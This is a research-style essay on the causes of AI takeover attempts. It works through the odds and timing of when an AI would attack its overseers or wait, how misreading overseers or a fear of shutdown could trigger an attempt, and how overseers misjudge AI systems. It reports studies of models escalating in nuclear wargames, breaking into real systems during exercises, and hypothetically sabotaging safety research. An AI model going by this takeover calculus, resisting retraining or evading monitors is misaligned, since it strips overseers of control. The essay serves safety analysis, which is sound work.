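An AI that knew about the unilateralist's curse could allow for it. Bostrom and colleagues compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Sensible bidders therefore bid less than their own estimate. Similarly, when more agents could each take a risky action, each should require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. In one version of the model, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, while each of four agents should wait for an estimate one standard deviation above zero.

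*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* extends this argument with the example of a group of researchers who could each publish a risky paper, but the reasoning also fits AI systems. Suppose five AIs consider the same takeover plan, which has a 50% chance of working, and each judges it correctly 75% of the time. One concludes that it would work. Based only on its own judgement, that AI should be 75% confident. But if the other four would have acted on a favourable judgement and none has, all four must have judged that the plan would fail. Given one favourable judgement and four unfavourable ones, the plan has a 1 in 28 chance of working, or 3.6%.

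But if every AI reasoned like this, all of them would hold back whatever they thought of the plan, and their restraint would reveal nothing. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* proposes that each agent act on a favourable judgement only some of the time. If 15 researchers are each right 75% of the time and want to publish a paper only if it is more likely to help than harm, each would publish after about 15% of favourable judgements. A harmful paper would then come out 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they all followed their own judgement.

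Competing AI systems would find each other's restraint much harder to interpret than the researchers would, because the researchers all want the same thing and don't care who publishes. An AI might hold back because it has no wish to take over, because it has less access to important computers, or because it expects to be stronger next year. None of these reasons implies that it has found a flaw in the plan. An AI's odds of success also depend partly on its own abilities, and its rivals' behaviour reveals little about those. The correction is therefore most useful for the part of the problem that all the AIs share, such as how quickly humans could shut down a data centre. An AI that overrates its own judgement might also assume that it had noticed something the others had missed.

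### Could a capable AI be so wrong?

One commenter on LessWrong replied to McCluskey that training would remove AIs that judge their own ability poorly. A badly calibrated AI that traded shares, for example, would lose money, and its developers would presumably change or replace it. McCluskey had already accepted that AI systems would be well calibrated about predictions that are easy to test. But a trading loss could teach an AI to distrust its forecasts of share prices without teaching it anything about how an army would respond to a cyberattack.

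If an AI found that it succeeded 60% of the time when it expected to succeed 80% of the time, it could still lower all its estimates. But because of the hard-easy effect, a correction based mostly on ordinary work might be too small for a takeover.

The same reply expressed doubt that an AI could be intelligent enough to make a serious attempt yet badly misjudge whether it would work. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make clumsy mistakes, so a disaster that humans survived would almost certainly come from a much less intelligent one. This is compatible with McCluskey's argument, in which the AI that acts first is weaker than the one that could win. The disagreement is over whether that weaker AI would be strong enough to try anything serious.

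If AI systems learn to judge their chances before they come close to being able to win, the weak ones will predict that they would fail and will hide their intentions. In the discussion of Hubinger's post, one participant compared them to a mutinous crew who hide their plans until enough sailors have joined. The captain may see no failed mutiny before the successful one, even though the crew's strength grew steadily. But an AI's chances would be harder to judge, because it could not test the defences against it without revealing itself. Mutineers can at least talk to one another and count their supporters. Measurements so far give little support to the idea that AI systems will learn to judge their chances first. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra could solve nine open problems in mathematics but predicted that it would solve about six times as many.

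In the comments on *Can the AI afford to wait?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter guessed that by the time an AI had more than about a 5% chance of taking over, its thinking would be quite rational. Another agreed about its general understanding of the world but thought it might reason badly about its own values and its future selves, because training had not selected for skill at that. An AI needs this kind of reasoning to decide whether to act now or later.

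### When waiting is worse

An AI can have a good reason to act even when its chances of success are poor. In Saklakov's model, where a takeover always succeeds, the AI should confront humans either immediately or never, because every delay adds to the risk of shutdown. A real AI might become stronger by waiting, and would then have to weigh its improved chances against the risk of losing the opportunity.

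Suppose an AI has a 0.10 chance of success now and would have a 0.60 chance in a year. It cares only about taking over, and failure has no other downside for it. If it is certain to be running in a year with the same goals, it should wait. If there is a 90% chance that it will lose its opportunity by then, waiting gives it a 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06 chance of success, so it should act now. The two options are equally good when it has a one in six chance of keeping the opportunity.

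*Can the AI afford to wait?* considers how an AI that waits might lose its chance to act. Further training might change its goals, which from its present point of view could be as bad as defeat. Its developer might abandon it for reasons unrelated to its behaviour, such as the release of a better model. An AI that understood its own training might try to protect its goals, but it might become capable of attempting a takeover before it learned to do so. In that case, its first attempt could be hurried and badly prepared. *Preparing for a warning shot* likewise suggests that because developers retrain and replace models so often, a model that expected its values to change might make a clumsy or partial attempt.

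An AI might also feel pressure to act before rival AI systems with different values do. McCluskey made this point in reply to the objection that an AI would take time to improve its judgement. One reader noted that the same pressure could push even an AI that was not overconfident into an attempt. The reader also suggested that such systems might cooperate without communicating, with each holding back and the eventual winner giving the others some of what they wanted. McCluskey replied that this kind of cooperation would probably be harder for an AI to develop than good calibration.

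An AI could also leave the attempt to a more capable successor. In the example above, the AI does better to wait for a successor with a 0.60 chance of winning if the chance that the successor would serve the AI's goals is more than one in six. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) describes a hypothetical early AI that knows it has no reasonable prospect of seizing power and never tries. This AI secretly sabotages safety research, partly to stop humans from discovering or changing its goals.

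Redwood Research describes three ways a successor might serve an earlier AI's goals, and doubts that an AI could rely on any of them. The two AIs might happen to want the same thing, but this is impossible if each cares only about itself, and developers could make it less likely by changing the training data between models. The successor might reward the earlier AI for its help, but the two could not agree on terms in advance. The earlier AI might also shape its successor's goals during training, but it would have to do so in secret, and its developer had failed to give it the intended goals even without that constraint. An AI that shared these doubts would have less reason to wait.

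### Telling the causes apart

An AI could make a weak, early attempt because it overrated itself, because it was risk-seeking, or because it correctly judged that waiting was worse. Overseers who discovered such an attempt might assume the first explanation. The table compares three AI systems that each make an attempt with a true chance of success of 0.10.

| | Overestimates its odds | Seeks risk | Is right that waiting is worse |
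|---|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of success | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Value of not acting now | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| If it learned its true odds | It would hold back | It would still act | It would still act |
| If it were sure of keeping its goals and position | It would still act | It would still act | It would wait |

The last two rows suggest experiments. In a simulated environment, researchers could give an AI accurate odds in some runs and a guarantee against retraining in others, and see which prevented an attempt. The AI would have to believe what it was told and believe that the simulation was real. Even a guarantee that worked might only postpone the attempt until the AI was stronger.

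Other evidence could come from outside the attempt. If an AI had overrated its chances in many exercises against monitors, error would be a likely explanation. Its choices between gambles with known odds would show whether it tends to seek risk. Mikaelson and colleagues found that recent models were mostly close to risk-neutral or cautious in such choices. If those small gambles are a guide, risk-seeking is the least likely of the three explanations for current systems.

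The timing of an attempt would help show whether a deadline prompted it. Attempts under time pressure should cluster before retraining, retirement or the release of a rival, while overconfident systems should act whenever an opportunity looks good enough. Overseers would also need to compare what the AI believed about its future with what its developer had planned, because an AI that judged its odds of success correctly could still have acted on a misperception, such as a false belief that it would be retrained the next day.

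Overconfidence and a deadline can also combine to make an AI act first. Suppose an AI's true chance of success is 0.10, it believes the chance is 0.15, and a coming retraining has reduced the value of waiting from 0.20 to 0.12. The AI acts because 0.15 exceeds 0.12, but it would have waited if its estimate had been accurate or if it had faced no deadline.

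## Errors in modelling the opponent

An AI can know its own abilities exactly and still misjudge its chance of a successful takeover, because that chance depends partly on what its overseers do. Suppose an AI knows that it will win 60% of the time if its overseers take a day to react, and 5% of the time if they react within an hour. If q is the probability that they react slowly, its chance of winning is

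0.60q + 0.05(1 − q)

The true value of q is 0.2, so the AI's chance of success is 0.16. But the AI thinks q is 0.7 and puts its chance at 0.435. Because that is above its attempt threshold of 0.30, it makes an attempt that a better forecast of its overseers would have prevented.

The AI overestimates its chance of winning by 0.275, which is its error about q (0.5) multiplied by the difference that the overseers' speed makes to that chance (0.55). Misjudging the overseers matters most when the outcome depends heavily on how fast they respond. It hardly matters if the AI would lose even to a slow response or win even against a fast one.

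### Capabilities, intentions and resolve

*Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (Jervis, 1976) describes how leaders misread an adversary's intentions and can set off a spiral of hostility even when the two sides have little to fight about. *Misperception and the Causes of War* (Levy, 1983) examines how misjudging the capabilities and intentions of adversaries and third states can lead to war. Leaders may become overconfident, try threats or concessions that fail, enter an arms race, strike first to avoid being struck, or neglect to deter an attack they did not expect.

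Resolve deserves separate treatment here because it affects an AI's decision differently from the overseers' other intentions. Each kind of error can lead an AI to attempt a takeover or to refrain from one:

| What the AI misjudges | Error that favours an attempt | Error that favours holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | It does not know about a monitor that would catch it | It fears a monitor that does not exist |
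| Intentions | It expects its overseers to shut it down or break a promise, and they would not | It expects a generous offer that they do not plan to make |
| Resolve | It expects them to give in, and they would fight on | It expects them to fight on, and they would give in |

Errors about the opponent's capabilities and resolve mainly change the AI's estimate of its chance of winning, while errors about the opponent's intentions mainly change what it expects to get without fighting. In the first example of an attempt threshold, an AI with a 0.25 chance of success held back when its peaceful share was 0.20 but made an attempt when it was 0.05. If that AI has a share of 0.20 and wrongly concludes that its overseers plan to cut it to 0.05, it makes an attempt even though its estimate of its odds is correct.

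An error about an opponent's intentions can also give an AI reasons both to wait and to act. An AI that wrongly thinks its overseers trust it will expect them to treat it well, which favours waiting, but also to be off guard, which favours acting.

Most of these errors occurred in the world wars. According to *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988), few people expected Germany's blitzkrieg to defeat France. Hitler underestimated his opponents' resolve, doubting in the summer of 1939 that Britain would fight and expecting it to make peace the following spring. In 1941, Japan's leaders believed that the United States would be willing to fight and lose a limited war.

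Countries outside the original dispute did much to decide both world wars, and the combatants had paid too little attention to them. An AI could predict its own developer's response well but overlook other companies, governments or AI systems that might come to the developer's aid. However, Jervis warns against concluding that leaders are usually too optimistic about neutral countries, because leaders who were too pessimistic may have stayed at peace, leaving no war for historians to study.

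### Forecasting an opponent in a nuclear crisis

In simulated crises, AI systems have often predicted their opponent well and then made their worst errors when the stakes were highest. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

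Each turn, a model assessed the crisis and its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next action. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match. Both sides acted at the same time. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that made them more extreme, and only the side that had the accident knew the change was accidental.

The models chose from 30 described actions. Payne gave each action a score that the models could not see, from −95 for complete surrender, through 450 for a limited nuclear strike, to 1,000 for full nuclear war. The scores show how far each forecast was from what the opponent did:

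| Model | Average error | Average bias | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low | Average error when too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% | 172 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% | 135 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% | 179 |

A positive bias means that opponents acted more aggressively than the model had forecast. GPT-5.2 tended to expect more restraint than opponents showed, while Gemini tended to expect less. Claude had almost no average bias because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. When it underestimated an opponent, its forecast was 172 points too low on average.

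The share of forecasts within 50 points is a generous measure of accuracy. Everything from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war lies between 3 and 100 points, so a forecast of military exercises (40) would still be within 50 points if the opponent launched deep air strikes (90).

GPT-5.2 also misread Claude by assuming that Claude reasoned the way it did. Claude often announced one action and then took a more aggressive one, apparently on purpose. GPT-5.2, which valued consistency, attributed this to poor self-control. If overseers deliberately enforced their rules unpredictably, an AI could similarly mistake this for incompetence.

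### A misleading record of restraint

GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost all four it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, partly because its opponents expected it to stay restrained.

In one of these games, GPT-5.2's government would fall if it lost, and the final turn was approaching. On turn 18 it announced a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional assault. Gemini had noticed that GPT-5.2 often did less than it announced, and for turn 19 it forecast all-out conventional war (100 points). GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes (725 points), 625 points above the forecast, and an accident then turned the campaign into full nuclear war.

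In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's unfulfilled threats might conceal preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only another threat. Claude made a similar error when it was close to victory with a turn to spare. It took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier threat as a sign of weakening resolve, and lost when GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities.

Gemini and Claude were right about how GPT-5.2 had behaved, but wrongly assumed that it would behave the same way when it was about to lose. Jervis distinguishes errors about another state's motives from errors about the situation it faces, and suggests that the second kind may cause more wrong predictions, even though scholars pay more attention to the first. An AI could make this error about overseers who had let it break minor rules for months. It could reasonably use their tolerance to predict how they would treat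 another minor breach, but not how they would respond to a takeover attempt.

Payne's results come from only 21 games, and deadlines may not fully explain GPT-5.2's change of behaviour, because the games with deadlines also had different storylines. The results do show that a model can identify a danger and still leave it out of its forecast.

The simulation is much weaker evidence about how well AI systems judge humans, because every opponent was another model. In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. Human governments sometimes back down, and Jervis finds it striking how little each side in the Cold War suffered from retreats it had expected to be damaging. An AI that learned about conflict only from games like Payne's would underestimate how often people concede, and might be deterred unnecessarily.

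### Do AI systems expect people to be too rational?

Older language models predicted that people would choose more rationally than they do. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models from 2024 to predict which of two gambles a person would pick, across a large set of such choices. They compared the predictions with real people's choices and with a simple rational rule of picking the gamble with the higher average payoff.

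When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o reason step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the rational rule, compared with only 0.48 for the choices people made. More capable models generally followed the rule more closely. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, GPT-4o gave answers that were less rational and closer to what humans had chosen.

People make a similar mistake about one another. In a second experiment, the models inferred people's preferences from their choices, and GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human observers. The models may therefore have picked up an assumption that people make about each other.

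Later researchers have used a game in which every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50 and the best guess about 33. But if everyone guesses 33, the best guess is 22, and repeating this reasoning eventually leads to 0, though people rarely take it that far. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategizing with AI* that most of the 2024 models they tested picked lower numbers than human players had, as if the models faced more sophisticated opponents.

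Newer models adjust to the opponent. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, tested 28 models and found that 21 of them guessed much higher against humans than against other AI systems, with typical guesses of 20 and 0 respectively. This is another reason to doubt that Payne's results carry over to human opponents, since a model may reason differently about people.

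A guess of 20 is reasonable against many groups of people. In an earlier experiment that Alekseenko and colleagues describe, students playing in groups of 18 guessed 29 on average, which made the winning number about 19. Audiences at academic conferences guessed 19 on average, which made the winning number about 13, so a player who guessed 20 would have underestimated them. Neither result suggests that the newer models overestimate human rationality, at least in this game.

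A model that succeeds at a famous game may not succeed in an unfamiliar crisis. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that models handle such games by recalling published solutions. A model could also recall how people play from published experiments, yet be unable to predict human behaviour in a situation nobody has written about.

Very strong play does not show that an AI can model its opponent. In the card games of *GENSTRAT* (2026), 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions were as good as the best available move against a theoretically perfect opponent, but the results suggest that reasoning about the particular opponent did not yet help models win. In a two-player game with fixed rules, an AI can play safely without knowing anything about the other player. A takeover attempt has no fixed rules, so an AI would have to predict which moves its overseers would even consider.

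### When resistance looks irrational

An AI that overestimated its overseers' rationality might also overestimate its chance of success, because it would expect them to give in whenever resisting would leave them worse off than surrendering. Suppose an AI gains control of computer systems that its overseers depend on, and offers to leave them 0.20 of the prize if they stand down. Destroying those systems would certainly defeat the AI but leave the overseers with only 0.15. The AI expects them to prefer 0.20, and estimates a 90% chance that they will stand down.

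If the overseers stand down, the AI gets 0.80, and if they resist it gets nothing. The AI believes there is a 90% chance that they will stand down, so it values the attempt at 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, which is more than its peaceful share of 0.40. But if the overseers are angry and the real chance is 40%, the attempt is worth only 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32, and the AI should have kept its peaceful share. Its error was in predicting how the overseers would respond, since it judged its own abilities and the consequences of resistance correctly.

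The ultimatum game gives some reason to expect such resistance. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer. If they reject it, both get nothing. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but, as Teo notes, people often reject offers below about 30%. The AI's offer of 20% falls in that range. But these experiments involve small sums, and overseers facing ruinous losses might resist less often.

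Resistance can also be more rational than it looks. Jervis points out that a country might fight a war it knows it will lose to show other countries that it will fight. Overseers of many AI systems could likewise accept a terrible loss in a conflict with one of them to show the others that they will fight. An AI that counted only the stakes of its own dispute would wrongly expect the overseers to give in.

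An AI could also predict the average person well but misjudge the particular opponent it faces. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie et al., 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on data from economic games and personality surveys. General-purpose models predicted people's average behaviour more accurately than models trained on behavioural data, but tended to underestimate how much people differ.

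Suppose an AI's plan will fail if any one of ten people resists its threats, and the threats work only on people whose resolve is below 60 on some scale. If resolve is normally distributed with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20, about 16% of people are above 60, and the chance that all ten give in is 18%. An AI that has the right mean but thinks the standard deviation is 10 expects only about 2% of people to be above 60, and puts the chance that all ten give in at 79%.

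### Mistaking the real world for a test

An AI can also misjudge its situation, including whether its actions have real effects. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

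In July, Anthropic attributed the behaviour to the models' false belief that the real systems were part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models had also discounted evidence that the systems were real. Separate copies of one model, Claude Mythos 5, were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them individual pieces of the same evidence without the earlier context. Having a task to finish seems to have affected how the model interpreted the evidence.

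Anthropic then reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model acknowledged more readily that it might do harm, but it mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A false belief therefore cannot fully explain its behaviour. Anthropic also blames recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when that could cause harm. In another case, an internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, although it continued in most reruns.

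Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or had tried to evade oversight. The models harmed outside parties without deciding to fight their overseers, so a theory about when an AI prefers fighting to settling would not have predicted the incidents. If an AI took the steps of a takeover because it believed it was completing an exercise, it would not be attempting a takeover, since it would not mean to seize lasting control, but it could still do severe damage.

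An AI that did want control could make the same kind of error in either direction. It might behave well and miss a real opportunity because it thought it was being tested, or it might attempt to take control during a test it thought was real, and so reveal its goals to its overseers.

In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 case, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the copy.

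### A mistaken fear of shutdown

Suppose an AI attempts a takeover because it wrongly believes that its overseers are about to shut it down. The AI and its overseers both correctly put its chance of success at 0.25. The AI also knows that fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.10, so an attempt is worth 0.15 to it. In fact, the overseers have no plan to shut it down, and it would get a share of 0.30 if it stayed peaceful.

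If the AI knew this, it would do nothing. But it gives a probability h to an imminent shutdown that would leave it with nothing, so it values its peaceful share at only 0.30 × (1 − h). An attempt looks better when

0.15 > 0.30 × (1 − h)

which is true whenever h is above 0.5. The AI acts if it thinks a shutdown is more likely than not.

The conflict comes entirely from this AI's misperception of the overseers' intentions. The AI estimates its chance of winning correctly, so it is not overconfident, and the two sides agree about the odds, so there is no mutual optimism. If the overseers would also lose 0.10 by fighting, the AI's real share already lies inside the bargaining range. Accurate information about the overseers' plans would stop the AI if the AI believed it.

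Jervis argues that states go to war more often because they fear the consequences of not fighting than because victory looks attractive. Japan's leaders overestimated their chances in 1941. But he thinks they did not need to expect victory to attack, because avoiding war meant giving up their domination of China, which they equated with national ruin. He also suggests that leaders in such a position may exaggerate their chance of victory to convince themselves that there is a way out. A similar effect is conceivable in AI systems, given the biased reasoning in Anthropic's incidents, though the models there were trying to finish a task rather than to survive.

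Whether the AI's belief was irrational depends on the evidence it had at the time. Suppose the AI loses access to its tools. This always happens before a shutdown, but routine maintenance also causes it in 10% of periods without a shutdown. If shutdowns happen in 5% of periods, the chance that one is coming is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.095), or about 34%. An AI that worked this out would wait. An AI that ignored how rare shutdowns are and started from even odds would put the chance at 91% and act.

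The false belief could be reasonable if shutdowns were more common. If they happened in 15% of periods, the same loss of access would make a shutdown about 64% likely, and an AI that reasoned correctly would act even when the cause was only maintenance.

Payne's simulation included a related scenario, in which models were told in an intelligence briefing that their opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that whoever struck first would probably survive. In one game, Gemini chose full nuclear war by the fourth turn. In another, Claude, given the same warning, recognised on the fourth turn that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. The briefing also stated that failing to act first meant certain destruction, so the scenario is better evidence of how models act on a belief that an attack is coming than of how easily they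 form one.

An AI's mistaken expectation of shutdown could also bring the shutdown about. An AI that expected to be shut down might hide copies of itself. Overseers who found the copies would have good reason to shut it down, even if they had never considered doing so before. Anyone who later investigated the conflict would have to establish whether the overseers planned the shutdown before the AI hid the copies, because the shutdown order alone would make the AI's fear look justified.

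## How overseers misjudge AI systems

Overseers, too, can misjudge the AI's chance of winning. Their estimate, pH, influences what they offer the AI and how carefully they guard against it. Goldstein expects this estimate to differ from the AI's own and gives ten relevant reasons.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

Seven of the ten are reasons why anybody would struggle to predict the winner:

- Benchmarks measure AI abilities poorly, and there is no obvious way to turn a percentage of correct test answers into a chance of victory.
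- The two sides might fight over information and control of the internet, and few past conflicts resemble that.
- AI systems differ physically from humans, so biological and chemical weapons may not affect them.
- AI and humans have never fought a war.
- Developers have little insight into how an AI arrives at its plans.
- An AI may behave unexpectedly in settings unlike those in which people tested it.
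- AI systems make decisions much faster than people do.

Goldstein recognises that these problems alone do not make the two sides disagree. If neither side has any idea who would win, and both put the AI's chance at 0.50, the belief gap is zero. His other three reasons explain why the estimates might diverge. AI systems and humans may analyse the same data differently, humans may assume that AI will always be docile, and each side may bluff.

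The first seven can also widen the gap if they leave one side better informed than the other:

| Reason | Does it make the odds uncertain for both sides? | Could it push their estimates apart? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak measures of ability | Yes | Yes, if the AI hides abilities during tests |
| New kinds of conflict | Yes | Yes, if the AI has secretly broken into its overseers' systems |
| Physical differences | Yes | Only a little |
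| No track record | Yes | Indirectly, because no past result can settle a disagreement |
| Opaque systems | Yes | Yes, if the AI knows its own plans better than its overseers do |
| Unpredictable behaviour in new settings | Yes | Only a little, since the AI may not foresee its own behaviour either |
| Different speeds | Yes | Only a little |
| Different ways of reasoning | Not necessarily | Yes |
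| Belief that AI is docile | No | Yes |
| Bluffing | It adds to existing uncertainty | Yes |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. A model that held back during tests would have information about its chances in a conflict that its overseers lacked. Secret break-ins to computer systems would have a similar effect. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that an opponent had already compromised its computers. Their warning concerns rival states, but overseers could be just as unaware of an AI's break-ins.

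Uncertainty also makes large disagreements more likely even when neither side has secrets. Suppose both estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the AI's estimate exceeds the overseers' by more than 0.20 only about 0.2% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.20, this happens 24% of the time. With the same standard deviation of 0.20, it happens only 6% of the time if the two sides tend to make the same mistakes, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Goldstein's first seven reasons make the errors larger, and different ways of reasoning make them less alike.

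Forecasting contests partly measure how differently AI systems and people reason about uncertain events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems by 0.26 points per question, a lead too small to distinguish from chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. This does not refute Goldstein, because equally accurate forecasters can still disagree about particular questions, but they have less room to disagree as they both get closer to the truth. AI systems and people may still not converge on the odds of a takeover, since neither has past cases to learn from.

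Goldstein thinks bluffing may have an unusually large effect between AI and humans, because overseers who know little about an AI's abilities cannot easily check its claims. An AI might exaggerate or conceal its strength, so overseers could overestimate or underestimate it.

### Do people expect AI to be docile?

According to Goldstein, many people doubt that AI systems could ever become full agents, and may assume that any such agents would be "docile slaves". Decision-makers who thought this would not consider bargaining with an AI. They would in effect set their own chance of winning to 1, which makes pH zero.

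Much of the public now seems to take the danger more seriously than that. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 11% were not concerned at all. In a Politico poll of the United States, Canada and four European countries, more than half of adults in each country saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to the Romanian outlet Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

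However, concern is a poor measure of what people think the odds are. Someone who gives AI a 2% chance of destroying humanity could reasonably be very concerned. Many people may also fear AI as a weapon rather than as an opponent. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers another poll, in which eight in ten Americans wanted AI kept under human control. People can want this whether or not they think control would be easy. To test Goldstein's claim directly, pollsters could ask how likely a developer would be to regain control of an AI that was resisting shutdown.

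Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, lectured on AI takeover in 2026. According to the introduction to Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he thinks the odds of a takeover would be roughly even if people built AI as fast as they could. He also argues that shutting AI down is harder than it sounds, and lists hacking, persuasion, robots and new weapons among the advantages AI systems could have.

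Christiano's coin flip combines the chance that AI systems make an attempt with the chance that an attempt succeeds, so it is not an estimate of pH. An overall risk of 50% could come from an 80% chance of exactly one attempt with a 62.5% chance of success, or from ten independent attempts with about a 7% chance of success each. Two people who agree about the overall risk could therefore disagree greatly about how likely any particular attempt is to succeed.

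Overseers can take misalignment seriously in general and still explain away a particular case. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", ITmedia reported in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. But Anthropic also told Congress that the incidents in which its models broke into outside systems were best understood as the result of a configuration error rather than evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked this back, according to a list of criticisms of the company that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

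Goldstein's claim is therefore too strong as a description of people in 2026. A weaker claim is more plausible, that overseers accept that some future AI could defeat them but underestimate the chances that the one they are running could.

### A record of expecting too little

The evidence is better on how people predict AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The table includes two of Todd's own forecasts, which predicted faster progress than most, and a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

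| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by METR | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
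| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Not yet (most forecasters) | None so far |

Todd thinks his early forecasts were too low partly because he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. A jump from 2% to 4% can reflect as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so scores that look stuck near zero can soon climb quickly.

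Some forecasts have been more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where forecasters underestimated the score by 20 percentage points. Cybench is only one test, but hacking matters more to a takeover than most of the other skills in the forecasts. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey of 352 AI scientists from six years before ChatGPT became popular, and judged their predictions about right overall. Underestimating AI progress is therefore a fair description of forecasters' recent record, but not a fixed human bias.

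Overconfidence seems more consistent. Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain various future results. On a question about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and so different that at most half could be right, whatever the result. He found overconfidence across all the questions, and Friedman found it among the national security officials he surveyed.

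### Why progress and takeover odds are different

Overseers can badly misjudge when a more capable AI will arrive and still judge its chances of defeating them correctly once it does. Suppose they know that an AI at today's level would have a 0.05 chance of defeating them, and one at the next level a 0.20 chance. They expect the next level in 2028, but it arrives in 2027. If they test the new model and recognise what it can do, their estimate of its chance, pH, rises to the correct 0.20. If they keep relying on the forecast, pH stays at 0.05, which is 0.15 too low.

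The odds also depend on the overseers' defences, and the same progress can improve those defences. Better AI can find security flaws for overseers to fix and watch other AI systems for signs of trouble. Someone who underestimated both attack and defence could still estimate the odds about right.

It also takes time for an AI's abilities to give it power over the world. The forecasters who badly underestimated AI in mathematics correctly predicted that GDP and employment would hardly have changed by now. This is only partly reassuring, because economic growth from AI depends on thousands of companies adopting it, whereas an AI that already had access to critical computers would not need to wait for that adoption.

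### METR's reviews of Anthropic

If forecasts are unreliable, overseers have to measure what their AI systems can do and whether they are misaligned. Anthropic's August report argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

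A test that would nearly always give a reassuring result provides little information, so overseers can reasonably doubt an assessment's methods even if they accept its conclusion. Suppose overseers think there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. Their assessment would report a low risk 95% of the time if the risk were low, and 70% of the time if it were high. A report of low risk should then reduce their estimate of the chance that the risk is high only to about 16%.

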